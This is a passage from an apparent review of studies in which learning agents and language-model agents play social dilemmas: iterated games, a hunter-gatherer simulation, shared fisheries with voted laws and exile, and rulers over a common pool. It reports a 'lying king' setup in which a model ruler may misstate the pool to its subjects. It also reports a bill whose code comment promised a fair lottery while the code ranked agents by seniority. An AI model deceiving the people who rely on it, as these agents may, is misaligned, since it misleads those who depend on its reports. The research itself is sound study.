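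A conditional code can escape this trap if partners meet repeatedly. Under tit-for-tat, an agent cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Over ten rounds, a tit-for-tat agent earns 30 with another tit-for-tat agent and 19 with a defector, while a defector earns 22 with a tit-for-tat agent and 20 with another defector. Tit-for-tat agents do better than defectors when they make up more than one-ninth of the population. However, unconditional cooperators also earn 30 with tit-for-tat agents, so they can spread by chance and let defectors back in, as second-order free-riders do.

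### Moral theories as reward formulas

Tennant and colleagues tested how reinforcement-learning agents behave when their reward comes from a moral theory instead of the game's payoffs. They based the rewards on utilitarianism, which judges acts by total welfare; deontological ethics, which judges them by rules; and virtue ethics, which focuses on character traits.

| Agent | Reward in each round |
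|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue (equality) | 1 minus the gap between the payoffs divided by their sum |
| Virtue (kindness) | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

Another agent gave equal weight to equality and kindness. Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated every pairing 100 times.

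Most of these codes are unconditional in practice. For the utilitarian agent, cooperating raises the players' combined payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, from 5 to 6 against a cooperator and from 4 to 5 against a defector. Although the deontological rule looks conditional, it gives the agent no incentive to defect in return, because both moves earn 0 once the partner has defected. Only the equality agent has that incentive, since it earns 1 when both players make the same move and 0.4 when they don't.

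The selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. By the end of learning, it was exploiting the utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents in every run, although those four always cooperated with one another. An exploiter and the agent it exploits earn 5 points between them, compared with 4 for two selfish agents. But the exploiter gets 4 of the 5, leaving the moral agent with 1, which is less than it would have got by defecting.

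The equality agent protected itself by defecting against the selfish one. However, two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half of the runs, because they earn the same reward for equal payoffs whether those payoffs are low or high. They also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. With longer training, they slowly learned to cooperate fully.

How badly moral agents fare also depends on the game. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, the selfish agent reached mutual cooperation with each of the four cooperative types in over 40% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, where defecting against a cooperator earns less than cooperating, it did so in over 55%. An unconditional code is therefore less of a handicap when exploiting its followers isn't the most profitable option.

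None of these agents can die or change its moral code, so the experiment shows how much agents earn under each code but not whether the code would survive. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) adds deaths and births. Among agents that couldn't learn, the most self-sacrificing were more likely to die and reproduced less, and their behaviour disappeared.

Agents can also arrive at a conditional code without any moral reward. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), learners adjust how often they cooperate after a partner cooperates and after it defects, always in the direction that most improves their own payoff. When their learning rates varied, they converged on generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection, and their payoffs were close to the social optimum. When they all learned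 at the same rate, they converged on unconditional defection, with payoffs near zero.

### Mixed populations and the choice of partner

A follow-up paper, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), studied populations of 16 agents that chose their own partners. The nine types were the selfish agent, the four basic moral agents and four antisocial opposites, such as an anti-utilitarian agent that tries to minimise the total payoff and an aggressive agent that earns a reward for defecting. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other eight types.

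In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last moves, picked a partner and played one round. A cooperator whose partner defected now got 0, and two defectors got 1 each. The other payoffs stayed the same.

| Majority type | Result, averaged over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Cooperation rose slowly to about 70% and stayed there |
| Kind | Cooperation rose early, dipped, and returned to about 70% |
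| Deontological | Cooperation settled at about 60%, with much exploitation |
| Equality | Cooperation was lower still, and about half of the equal outcomes came from mutual defection |
| Anti-utilitarian | Cooperation was the lowest of all |

Total payoff followed much the same pattern and was highest in populations with utilitarian or kind majorities. The poorer player in each pair also did well in these populations, earning about 1.5 points on average. But moral agents generally earned less than selfish and antisocial ones, which benefited from others' cooperation without contributing to it.

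The deontological majority cooperated almost all the time but, surprisingly, preferred antisocial partners. Their rule forbids only defecting against a cooperator. Because agents in this simulation make a random move 5% of the time, anyone who plays with a cooperator will occasionally break the rule by accident. Playing with a known defector removes that risk, so the deontological agents sought out the aggressive and anti-utilitarian agents, which exploited them and did especially well. The deontological agents earned the least of all the types.

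Choosing partners could have had the opposite effect, since refusing to play with defectors is a conditional code. Tennant and colleagues cite an earlier study in which partner choice led even an entirely selfish population to cooperate, because selfish agents also prefer cooperative partners. *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024) studies self-interested agents that can leave a partner and get a random new one.

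The selfish agent in the mixed populations mostly defected, whichever type was in the majority. It cooperated most among equality agents, nearly 40% of the time. Its cooperation rate fell to 10% among utilitarians in the second half of training. The equality agents cooperated only about 40% of the time, so the majority that influenced the selfish agent most did not produce the highest total payoff.

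### A hunter-gatherer society

In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) test which moral types survive in a text-based world of hunter-gatherers. The agents run on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent loses health points over time and dies when they run out or when it reaches a maximum age. Gathering plants is safe but brings in little. Hunting brings in more and is more likely to succeed in a group, but a failed hunt injures the hunter. Agents can also talk, give each other health points, rob and fight.

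An agent that is old and healthy enough can reproduce, at a considerable cost in health. Its offspring inherit its moral type and start with so little health that they usually need food from a parent. Each run begins with two agents of each type:

- **Universal** agents help everyone and harm nobody, even those who exploit them
- **Reciprocal** agents help those who show similar concern for others
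- **Kin-focused** agents care for their relatives and treat everyone else as a means
- **Selfish** agents care only about themselves, and reproduce without looking after their young

The instructions assign these types, so the experiment tests which type survives rather than whether a language model is moral. As a check, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 infer each agent's type from its behaviour, and it was right 89% of the time.

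The simulation ran 20 times in four settings. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had a living member at step 80. Several types could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: plentiful food, two rounds of talk before each action, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
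| Costly communication: one round of talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the baseline, kin-focused agents accepted help from universal agents and put their surplus into their families, which could feed themselves once they were large enough. The universal agents were in effect helping to raise their competitors' children, much as unconditional cooperators raise the payoffs of defectors.

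Scarcity favoured the reciprocal agents, which could see everyone's type and exclude free-riders from their hunting groups. Selfish agents attacked one another as rivals, and kin-focused agents attacked selfish ones pre-emptively. Costly communication hurt the kin-focused agents because they wanted a firm commitment from others before joining a hunt, and one round of talk often wasn't enough to get it. Reciprocal agents could recognise trustworthy partners with little negotiation.

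The clearest evidence against the idea that conditional codes last longer came from hiding the agents' types. Reciprocal agents then had to infer whom to trust and sometimes rejected good partners, as also happened under the judging rules. Universal agents didn't have to judge anyone, and they quickly gained a good reputation because their behaviour never looked hostile. They survived in all four runs, so an unconditional code can last if something else removes its worst exploiters. Here, the selfish agents soon revealed themselves through their aggression and died out every time.

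### How much twenty runs can show

Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality are the most stable and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. Across all settings, universal agents survived in 12 runs, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. The difference between universal and reciprocal agents is too small to rank them, and the totals depend on how many runs each setting had.

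The collapse of the kin-focused agents is the best-supported difference between settings. They survived in six of the eight baseline runs and in none of the eight with scarce food or costly communication. If the setting made no difference, all six survivals would fall in the baseline runs only about 0.35% of the time (28 in 8,008). The improvement of universal agents with hidden types is much less certain. They survived in four of eight baseline runs and in all four runs with hidden types, and a change at least that favourable would occur by chance about 14% of the time. The figure for the reciprocal agents' improvement under scarcity is about 15%.

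With only two founders of each type, a few failed hunts can also end a lineage regardless of its morals. Zhou and colleagues repeated only the baseline with other language models, and kin-focused agents dominated seven of eight runs with Qwen-3.5 and five of eight with Kimi-K2.5. The paper's best-replicated result therefore favours a narrow moral circle, which fits poorly with its claim that broader circles generally do better.

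The evidence against selfishness is also weaker than it looks. Newborns usually need feeding, and selfish agents by definition don't feed them, which is a handicap that a more calculating egoist would avoid. Their attacks on one another may also reflect how a language model interprets "selfish". Zhou and colleagues state that selfish agents may win when communication is very costly, but these agents survived in only one of four runs in that setting.

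Generosity was also risky. One kin-focused parent gave so much health to its offspring that it could not recover. In other cases, moral agents relied on one another for later help, but none had anything to spare when they needed it.

### Moral framing against payoff

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) presents MoralSim, a test that gives language models a business decision in which the ethical option pays less. That option might be reporting earnings truthfully under a contract, respecting users' privacy, or making a cleaning product without harming the environment. The test does not assign the models a moral type or an explicit goal.

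In one example, two rival firms share 88 customers, each worth 1 unit of profit. If both firms use the safe formula, each earns 44. If only one uses a cheaper, harmful formula, that firm earns 66 and the other earns 22. If both use it, the resulting scandal leaves them with 30 each.

Backmann and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 against a partner that always cooperated and one that always defected. Each model played two games with each partner, in three moral scenarios and a neutral one, with and without a bankruptcy threat. The researchers ran each combination five times.

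| Model | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral | Matched partner's last move, moral | Stayed solvent when at risk, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 76% | 53% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 58% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 49% | 56% | 72% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% | 56% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% | 63% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% | 57% | 90% |
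| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 61% | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% | 56% | 100% |

Moral framing made every model cooperate more, but none did so consistently. Backmann and colleagues also report that payoffs fell as cooperation rose. This follows almost by definition from their payoff score, which compares each move with the best and worst replies to the partner's move in that round. Defecting is always the best reply, so a fully cooperative model scores near zero even if both players prosper.

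The threat of bankruptcy made every model less cooperative. A firm goes out of business if its monthly earnings fall below 20, which happens to an honest firm facing a cheat whenever the market has fewer than 80 customers. The two models that cooperated most stayed solvent in only about half of the rounds when they were at risk, while Qwen3, which hardly ever cooperated, always stayed solvent. As with the learning agents, following the stricter moral code was riskier.

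Some models responded to their partner's behaviour much more than others did. Half of the partners always cooperated and half always defected, so a model that ignored its partner would match the partner's last move half the time. A model that always copied its partner would match every time and cooperate in about half of the rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to copying its partner, and it responded strongly to partners that always defected. DeepSeek-R1 adapted to its partner in the public goods version of the cleaning-product scenario, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it defected whatever the partner did.

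Most models were more likely to be honest with a business partner under contract than to protect the environment or users' privacy, where the victims were outsiders. Backmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the contract scenario presents the other player as a partner, while the environment and privacy scenarios present it as a competitor.

The moral scenarios of the public goods game also lack the usual benefit of cooperation, because the program splits the pool equally between the two players without multiplying it. If a firm pays in 93 and its partner pays nothing, each gets 46.5. Contributing may still be right because of the contract or the harm to outsiders, but it doesn't increase the players' total money. And since a partner programmed to defect never changes, a conditional code has no chance of getting it to cooperate in these tests.

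## A fishery managed by language models

The partners in MoralSim followed a fixed program, so no model could persuade them. In GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, the other players are also language models, and they discuss what each has done. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim with no rules of conduct except those the agents agreed on in conversation. Later researchers used the same kind of fishery to study punishment, voting and written law.

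### Five agents and a lake

Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month they choose their catches privately and all at once. The program then reveals each catch, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. With $S_t$ for the stock in month *t*, *C* for the capacity and $r_i$ for agent *i*'s catch, next month's stock is

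$$S_{t+1} = \min\left(C,\; 2\left(S_t - \sum_i r_i\right)\right)$$

The simulation lasts 12 months, or until the stock falls below 5 tons and the lake collapses.

A full lake can supply 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons for each of the five agents. If one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each, the 40 tons left grow back to only 80. The group then has to limit its total catch to 30 tons for a month to refill the lake, so one agent's extra 10 tons reduce the next month's catch by 20. If everyone takes as much as possible in the first month, each gets 20 tons instead of the 120 that a year of restraint would bring.

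Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on three mathematically identical versions of the problem: the fishery, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. They ran each model five times per version. GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going for 12 months in only 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, and most of the others in none.

Much of the cooperation depended on conversation. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions, the four models with the best records overused the resource by 22%. Models that had to choose a catch on their own, outside the game, picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time.

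Piatti and colleagues then tried universalisation, the moral test of asking "what if everybody did that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. Societies lasted four months longer on average. However, the program calculated that amount for the agents, so they received a number as well as a moral principle. Societies of models that were better at this calculation also tended to last longer without the added sentence, so being given the number may explain much of the gain.

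One experiment tested whether an established norm could survive a greedy newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined them. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit without regard for the others, and it knew nothing of what had happened before. With the newcomer, 5 of 15 runs (33.3%) lasted the year, compared with 8 of 15 (53.3%) without it. If the newcomer made no difference, a drop at least that large would still occur about 23% of the time. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and the others persuaded it to take less.

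### What later runs changed

These results are for models from 2024, and the best of those models did better in the fishery than the pooled figures suggest. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated only the fishery, the easiest of the three versions, with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months in every run. The smaller GPT-4o mini emptied the lake in the first month, but when it was given the universalisation sentence, every agent caught the full 120 tons.

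Curvo and colleagues also mixed models within a society. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents persuaded one GPT-4o mini agent to cut its catch, and the fishery lasted the year. With two GPT-4o mini agents it lasted in one run out of three, and with three or four it never did. When one GPT-4o mini agent joined four GPT-4-turbo agents, the fishery collapsed after less than four months on average. The agents don't talk until after the first harvest, so persuasion may come too late to undo the damage.

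Changing the scenario had a larger effect than changing most of the models. Curvo and colleagues kept the same mathematics but replaced the fish with household rubbish, which agents had to remove before it made the house unlivable. Of the eleven models they tested in both scenarios, three lasted the full year in every run of the fishery, and eight did in every run of the rubbish scenario. Agents discussed taking turns removing the rubbish, which they never did with fishing, perhaps because the models' training data includes a lot about sharing chores.

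Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found similar sensitivity in later models, including GPT-4.1. The researchers told agents about their relations with one another, such as how favourably they regarded each other or how far they trusted each other's statements. In groups of three, friendly relations led to clearly more sustainable fishing than hostile ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Compared with giving agents no information about relations, friendly relations made little difference to GPT-4.1 in groups of five and helped or harmed other models depending on the setup. Even telling agents that their relations were neutral changed the results.

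Even without formal rules, a society's success in GovSim therefore depends on the model, its fellow agents and the wording. The next section covers studies by other researchers who added elected leaders and unequal harvest rights.

### Punishment, imitation and a voted policy

GovSim tells its agents how the fish reproduce. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, ten agents have to work that out from what happens to them and their neighbours. They choose how hard to fish, on a scale from 0 to 1, and see everyone's effort and total payoff. The lake holds up to 300 fish, and a stock of *R* left after the harvest grows by

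$$r R \left(1 - \frac{R}{300}\right)$$

Growth is fastest at 150 fish, where it equals 75*r*. In the harsh environment (*r* = 0.2) the lake can therefore supply at most 15 fish a round, or 1.5 per agent. In the rich one (*r* = 0.6) it can supply 45, or 4.5 per agent. A society fails as soon as the lake runs out of fish or one agent starves, so fishing too little can also cause failure.

After each harvest, an agent can punish one other agent by reducing its payoff. Each agent also revises its personal strategy based on how others have done, proposes a policy for the community, and votes on the proposals. The winning policy is a sentence that every agent reads in the next round. Agents judge for themselves whether someone has broken it.

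Among rule-of-thumb agents, cooperation collapsed faster after the researchers switched off punishment in round 15. This result is weak evidence about second-order free-riding, because the listed settings put the punisher's own cost at zero. Populations that started with altruism and low effort lasted longest in the harsh environment. In the rich environment, mixed populations did best, while some altruists starved because they caught too little.

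Each language-model agent started with an altruistic sentence, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". In the harsh environment, altruistic societies of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) outlasted selfish ones, but societies of smaller models collapsed early whichever kind of sentence they started with. In the rich environment, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival time, and the starting population explained only 2%. DeepSeek-R1 societies often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o societies usually lasted about 30 rounds.

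The policies they voted for suggest why. DeepSeek-R1 agents cut their effort from 1.0 to 0.6 within ten rounds. Later they raised it cautiously to between 0.6 and 0.65 and had richer villagers support poorer ones. GPT-4o agents took until round 30 to agree on an effort of 0.6 or less and then hardly changed the policy.

The researchers also removed imitation, voting or both, leaving the other settings alone. The table gives averages over three models, both environments and all starting populations. (The first figure is implied by the overall average of 21.0.)

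| What agents could use | Rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Imitation and a voted policy | About 23 |
| A voted policy only | 27.1 |
| Imitation only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

Imitation added almost nothing on its own and seems to have weakened voting. An agent that overfishes does well for a while, so agents that copy the most successful villager learn to overfish. Voting alone worked best in societies that started out selfish, which lasted 38.2 rounds on average. But it helped GPT-4o much less (16.7 rounds) than the other two models (32.3).

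### Laws written as code

A voted policy in this study is only a sentence, and an agent can ignore it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents instead write laws as short computer programs, which run automatically every round once passed. In this version of the fishery, called GovSim-SelfGovern, a law can cap catches, take back any excess, move fish between agents and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the fishery, but it cannot create fish.

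The stock doubles as before, but each of the five agents now needs 7 fish a round, so the group needs 35. The lake can supply up to half its capacity each round. An agent that catches fewer than 7 fish draws on its savings, and starves once they run out.

| Regime | Capacity over 12 rounds | Sustainable catch at the end | Compared with the 35 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Stays at 100 | 50 | 15 to spare |
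| Duress | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 2.5 short |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 7 short, enough for four agents |

Capacity falls by at most 15 a round. Under duress, catching half the capacity brings in 50, 42.5 and 35 fish in the first three rounds and 32.5 in each of the other nine. The total is 420, exactly what five agents need for 12 rounds, so they can all survive if they save the early surplus and waste nothing. Under fatal scarcity, the same policy brings in 379.5 fish, which is 40.5 too few. The catch is only 28 in each of the last nine rounds. If five agents share it equally, each gets 5.6 fish instead of the 7 they need, and all of them starve once their savings run out.

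After each harvest, the agents talk and each can propose one law. The program runs each proposal on a copy of the society and returns any that break the rules of the game to their authors. Voters see a one-sentence summary of each valid law and a list of what it would change immediately, but not its code. A law passes with a simple majority.

Rehm ran eight models from 2025 and 2026 five times each, with and without law-making. A society counts as "intact" if it completes all 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if it exiled some members.

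| Regime | Intact without laws | Intact with self-government |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% (21 of 40 runs) | 75.0% (30 of 40) |
| Duress | 5.0% (2 of 40) | 5.0% (2 of 40) |
| Fatal scarcity | 0% | 2.5% (1 of 40) |

The improvement under abundance is less certain than it looks. Rehm paired each self-governed run with an ungoverned run of the same model and starting point. The self-governed run did better in 12 of the 15 pairs whose results differed. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance 3.5% of the time, but Rehm made six comparisons of this kind, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21.1%.

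The gain was also uneven across models. Claude Haiku 4.5 emptied the lake in under three rounds on average without laws, but kept it intact in four out of five runs with them. GPT-5.4 Mini kept the lake intact in every run, with or without laws. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, keeping the lake intact in one run instead of three. Laws seem most useful to agents that overfish without them but can recognise a sensible limit when they vote on it.

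### Why exile fails at the vote

When the lake can feed only four, the society needs a law that reduces the number of agents or finds fish elsewhere. The agents had no trouble thinking of the former. Rehm counted 2,171 valid proposals across the three regimes:

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
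| Exile, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile that takes effect only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Hardly any of the exile laws mention an agent by name in the code. They contain a general rule, such as keeping only as many agents as the lake can feed, and the trial run reveals whom the rule would remove. Authors were often surprised by the result. They voted for their own bill 66% of the time if it caught only others, but 19% of the time if it caught them. (These figures are for fatal scarcity without extended reasoning.)

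Self-interest only partly explains the "no" votes. Under fatal scarcity, agents voted yes 6% of the time when a bill would remove them, and only 18% of the time when it would spare them. Some of the "no" votes may have been sensible, since 91 of the 118 bills that named victims would have removed at least two agents at once, though a full lake can feed four.

One bill that did pass shows that agents can vote for a law without knowing what it does. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent proposed an emergency limit on the population. A comment in the bill's code described a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. The trial run removed four of the five agents, including the bill's author. Three of those four voted in favour, and the bill passed 3–2.

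### Deferring the removal

Laws that delay exile pass more often, but they may also differ from other laws in many ways. Rehm therefore took one real law and changed only the timing. The law limits catches when fish are scarce and exiles any agent that falls short of 7 fish. In one version, fish are already scarce, so the ballot shows who will be exiled. In the other, the law has no effect until the stock falls to 10. Across the eight models, approval was 8.3% for immediate exile and 54.7% for delayed exile.

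A further test separated the timing from the naming of a victim:

| | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Removal only if the stock falls to 10 | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Timing mattered more than whether the victim was named. Naming the victim lowered approval of a deferred removal by 38.6 percentage points when the victim was the voter and by 5.5 points when it was someone else.

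Two-thirds of voters mentioned in their stated reasons that the deferred law could remove somebody, and 80% did when Rehm showed them the full code instead of the summary. Showing the code reduced support for both versions but did not close the gap between them.

Rehm concludes that what agents enact depends more on the form of the choice than on their ethics. A more charitable reading is that the agents responded to a real difference between the laws, since one removes someone today and the other removes someone only in an emergency that may never come. In the full simulations, a member was later removed in 28 of the 31 cases where agents passed a law with a named victim, but in only 24 of the 66 where they passed a deferred one. People might also accept a rule for deciding who leaves a sinking boat while refusing to throw anyone overboard in calm water. The agents may still have been careless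 about the risk, but their preference for the deferred law doesn't prove it.

### What a short note can do

Rehm also tested whether agents have a settled attitude to sacrifice. The same law removes one named agent from a lake with a fixed capacity of 56 fish. Over 12 rounds, the agents can together catch at most 28 fish in each of the first 11 rounds and all 56 in the last, for a total of 364. Five agents need 420 fish and four need 336, so removing one would save the rest.

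With no further guidance, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time. A short note at the start of the instructions changed this enormously:

- A note praising cooperation and personal sacrifice raised it to 91%.
- A note telling agents to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5%.

The notes made little difference when fish were plentiful and removing someone would save nobody. Rehm treats the 91% as an upper limit on the effect of framing, because the note also endorses removal and promises that sacrifice will be "rewarded" by the community's survival.

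Information about the victim's fate had less effect. Telling voters that the other agent would leave unharmed hardly changed their support for removing it, and telling them that it would not survive reduced support by 10 percentage points. A due-process note, which allowed removal only after a documented offence and a warning, reduced support by 28 points. The agent had done nothing wrong, so voters who changed their minds were following the rule. In every condition, voters reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots, which suggests that agents can recognise a moral problem without it determining their vote.

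This makes it unlikely that the model has a stable moral code like the one Zhou and colleagues assigned to their hunter-gatherers. Whoever writes the instructions can make the same model behave like a universalist or an egoist, at least on one ballot.

### Reasoning, a dictator and a treasury

Rehm tried three changes to the society under fatal scarcity. The first let the models reason at length before proposing and voting, the second let a single agent enact laws without a vote, and the third gave the society a treasury of 100 fish. The last column shows how many of the 200 starting members in each row were still in the fishery after round 12.

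| Fatal scarcity, 40 runs each | Intact runs | Runs that lasted with anyone left | Members left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laws | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 10 | 18 |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 11 | 15 | 33 |
| Dictator | 6 | 11 | 19 |
| Majority vote with a treasury | 11 | 13 | 56 |

Extended reasoning and the treasury each produced eleven intact runs. Agents that reasoned at length passed 30% of their exile bills, compared with 3% for agents that didn't, and all eleven of their intact societies had removed members. Agents with a treasury, by contrast, proposed far fewer exile bills, and ten of their eleven intact societies kept all five members. The treasury's 100 fish more than covered the shortfall of about 40.

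Still, the treasury had no effect until someone passed a law to distribute it. Only three of the eight models ever ended up with an intact society this way, and GPT-5.4 Nano never produced a valid law. Mistral Small 4 agents passed a welfare law that did not deduct its payments from the treasury. As with the deferred exile laws, the trial run left part of this law untested. The law passed the trial because nobody was poor enough to receive a payment yet, but the program would have cancelled the payments as soon as somebody was.

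Under a dictator, every exile bill took effect, but only 6 of 40 societies were intact, so the vote wasn't the only obstacle. The gain over majority vote could be due to chance (p = .062). All six intact societies came from Qwen 3.5 122B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dictators passed slightly fewer laws per run than majorities (3.3 against 3.7), and far fewer than majorities that reasoned at length (10.6). A dictator that reasons at length might do better, but Rehm did not test one.

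Exile may also work only if it comes early. All 7 societies that first removed someone in the first three rounds were intact, compared with 1 of the 6 that waited until the second half of the game. An early removal leaves more fish in the lake for everyone else, but the societies that acted early may also have been better run.

### When survival requires exile

Rehm's measure can count a society as "intact" even after it has expelled most of its members, which is a strange use of the word. Still, there is some reason to distinguish an orderly departure from uncontrolled starvation. If the lake can feed only four of five members, choosing one to leave is better than letting all five starve.

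But the measure gives no credit for keeping more members than necessary. The emergency law that promised a lottery removed four agents from a lake that could have supported four in good condition. One agent fished alone to the end, and this was the only intact society under majority vote in the fatal regime. This resembles an all-powerful agent keeping a fishery full by shutting everyone else out, except that most of the removed agents had voted for the law.

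Counting remaining members instead of intact societies gives a different ranking. Dictatorship raised the number of intact societies from one to six, but the number of remaining members only from 18 to 19. Extended reasoning left 33 members, or about two in each society that lasted, and the treasury left 56, or more than four in each. Under fatal scarcity, self-governing societies without extended reasoning or a treasury kept no more members than ungoverned ones, which also ended with 18.

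The count of members also has a limitation, because the game doesn't specify what happens to exiled agents. An agent that finds work elsewhere is harmed much less than one that starves. Neither measure reflects whether the agents to be exiled were chosen fairly. One law removed agents by their position in a list, and another, which passed, removed the newest members first, but neither required them to have broken a rule. The punishments in earlier cases were meant to change offenders' behavior, whereas these exiles are a way of rationing fish.

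The voters who rejected exile were therefore arguably upholding a moral rule against expelling the innocent, but the rule did not protect many of them. Under majority vote, 30 of the 40 societies had nobody left at the end. Dropping the rule was not enough to save people either, since 29 of the dictators' societies also ended with nobody left. The ten treasury societies that kept all five members alive relied on the 100 fish Rehm had given them at the start.

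## Unequal power, leaders and competing centres

Every villager in GovSim had the same right to fish, but a ruler may take more than the others, know more than they do, or decide on their behalf. Researchers have tested four possible restraints on rulers: a limit on what they can take, elections, oversight by other offices, and their subjects' freedom to leave.

### A ruler who harvests last

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each round, they take out money in steps of $3, and whatever remains doubles, up to $120. The pool collapses if less than $12 remains.

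An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves behind. Taking $12 therefore earns an agent $4 but lowers every agent's share of the remainder by $3, including its own. The taker gains $1 overall, and the group loses $8. The agents cannot talk, punish or form coalitions.

The simulation has four versions:

- **Equals**: all four agents choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30.
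- **Boss**: three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then takes up to $30.
- **King**: three peasants choose first, and the king can then take everything that is left.
- **Lying king**: only the king sees the true size of the pool, and it can tell the peasants any figure it likes.

All four agents in a society run on the same model. The table shows how many of five runs lasted the full 12 rounds.

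| Model | Equals | Boss | King | Lying king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All six (of 30)** | 27 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| **Average rounds survived** | 11.5 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Of the five other models tested, only Gemini 3.1 Flash matched GPT-4o's five surviving kingdoms, and only DeepSeek-V3.2 matched GPT-4o's three surviving kingdoms under a lying king.

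Even a completely selfish king has no reason to empty the pool before the last round, when it has no future income to lose. Suppose the three peasants take $15 each, which leaves $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns $20 and the pool refills. If it takes all $75, it earns $25 but the pool is gone. Emptying the pool therefore gains the king $5 once and loses it $20 in every later round.

GPT-4o kings came close to this strategy. They took moderate amounts for eleven rounds and then about $75 in the twelfth. GPT-4o mini kings took an average of $72.60 in the first round, and none of their kingdoms lasted beyond it. Yet the same model chose a sustainable amount on all 50 questions of a separate test, so the collapse wasn't simply due to bad arithmetic.

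The titles "king" and "peasant" don't seem to explain the results either. With the king renamed "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A", GPT-4o still sustained the pool in all five runs and GPT-4o mini still emptied it in all five.

### What a limit on the ruler changes

A boss and a king both move last and see what the others took, and they differ only in the $30 limit. Societies lasted longer under a boss than under a king in 22 of 30 matched pairs of runs, equally long in seven, and not as long in one.

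The limit helped GPT-5 the most. Its bosses took about $30 a round and its workers about $9 each, totalling $57, which is just low enough for the pool to refill. At those amounts the boss earns $25.75 a round and each worker $18.75, while an equal split of the sustainable harvest would give everyone $20. Cooperation persisted despite the unequal power because the workers took less to offset the boss's larger harvest.

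GPT-5 kingdoms lasted 3.8 rounds on average, and their four members earned about $185 in total. Under a boss, members earned an average of $235 each, and the boss earned more than that. Even a king that had kept all of its kingdom's earnings would have done better as a boss. Limits on a ruler can therefore benefit the ruler too, if it would otherwise destroy the source of its income.

The king and the peasants both overharvested. GPT-5 peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest in 64% of their decisions, compared with 8% for GPT-5 workers under a boss. In their written reasoning, the peasants often treated restraint as futile because nothing restrained the king. A ruler without limits can thus undermine cooperation among subjects even before taking anything.

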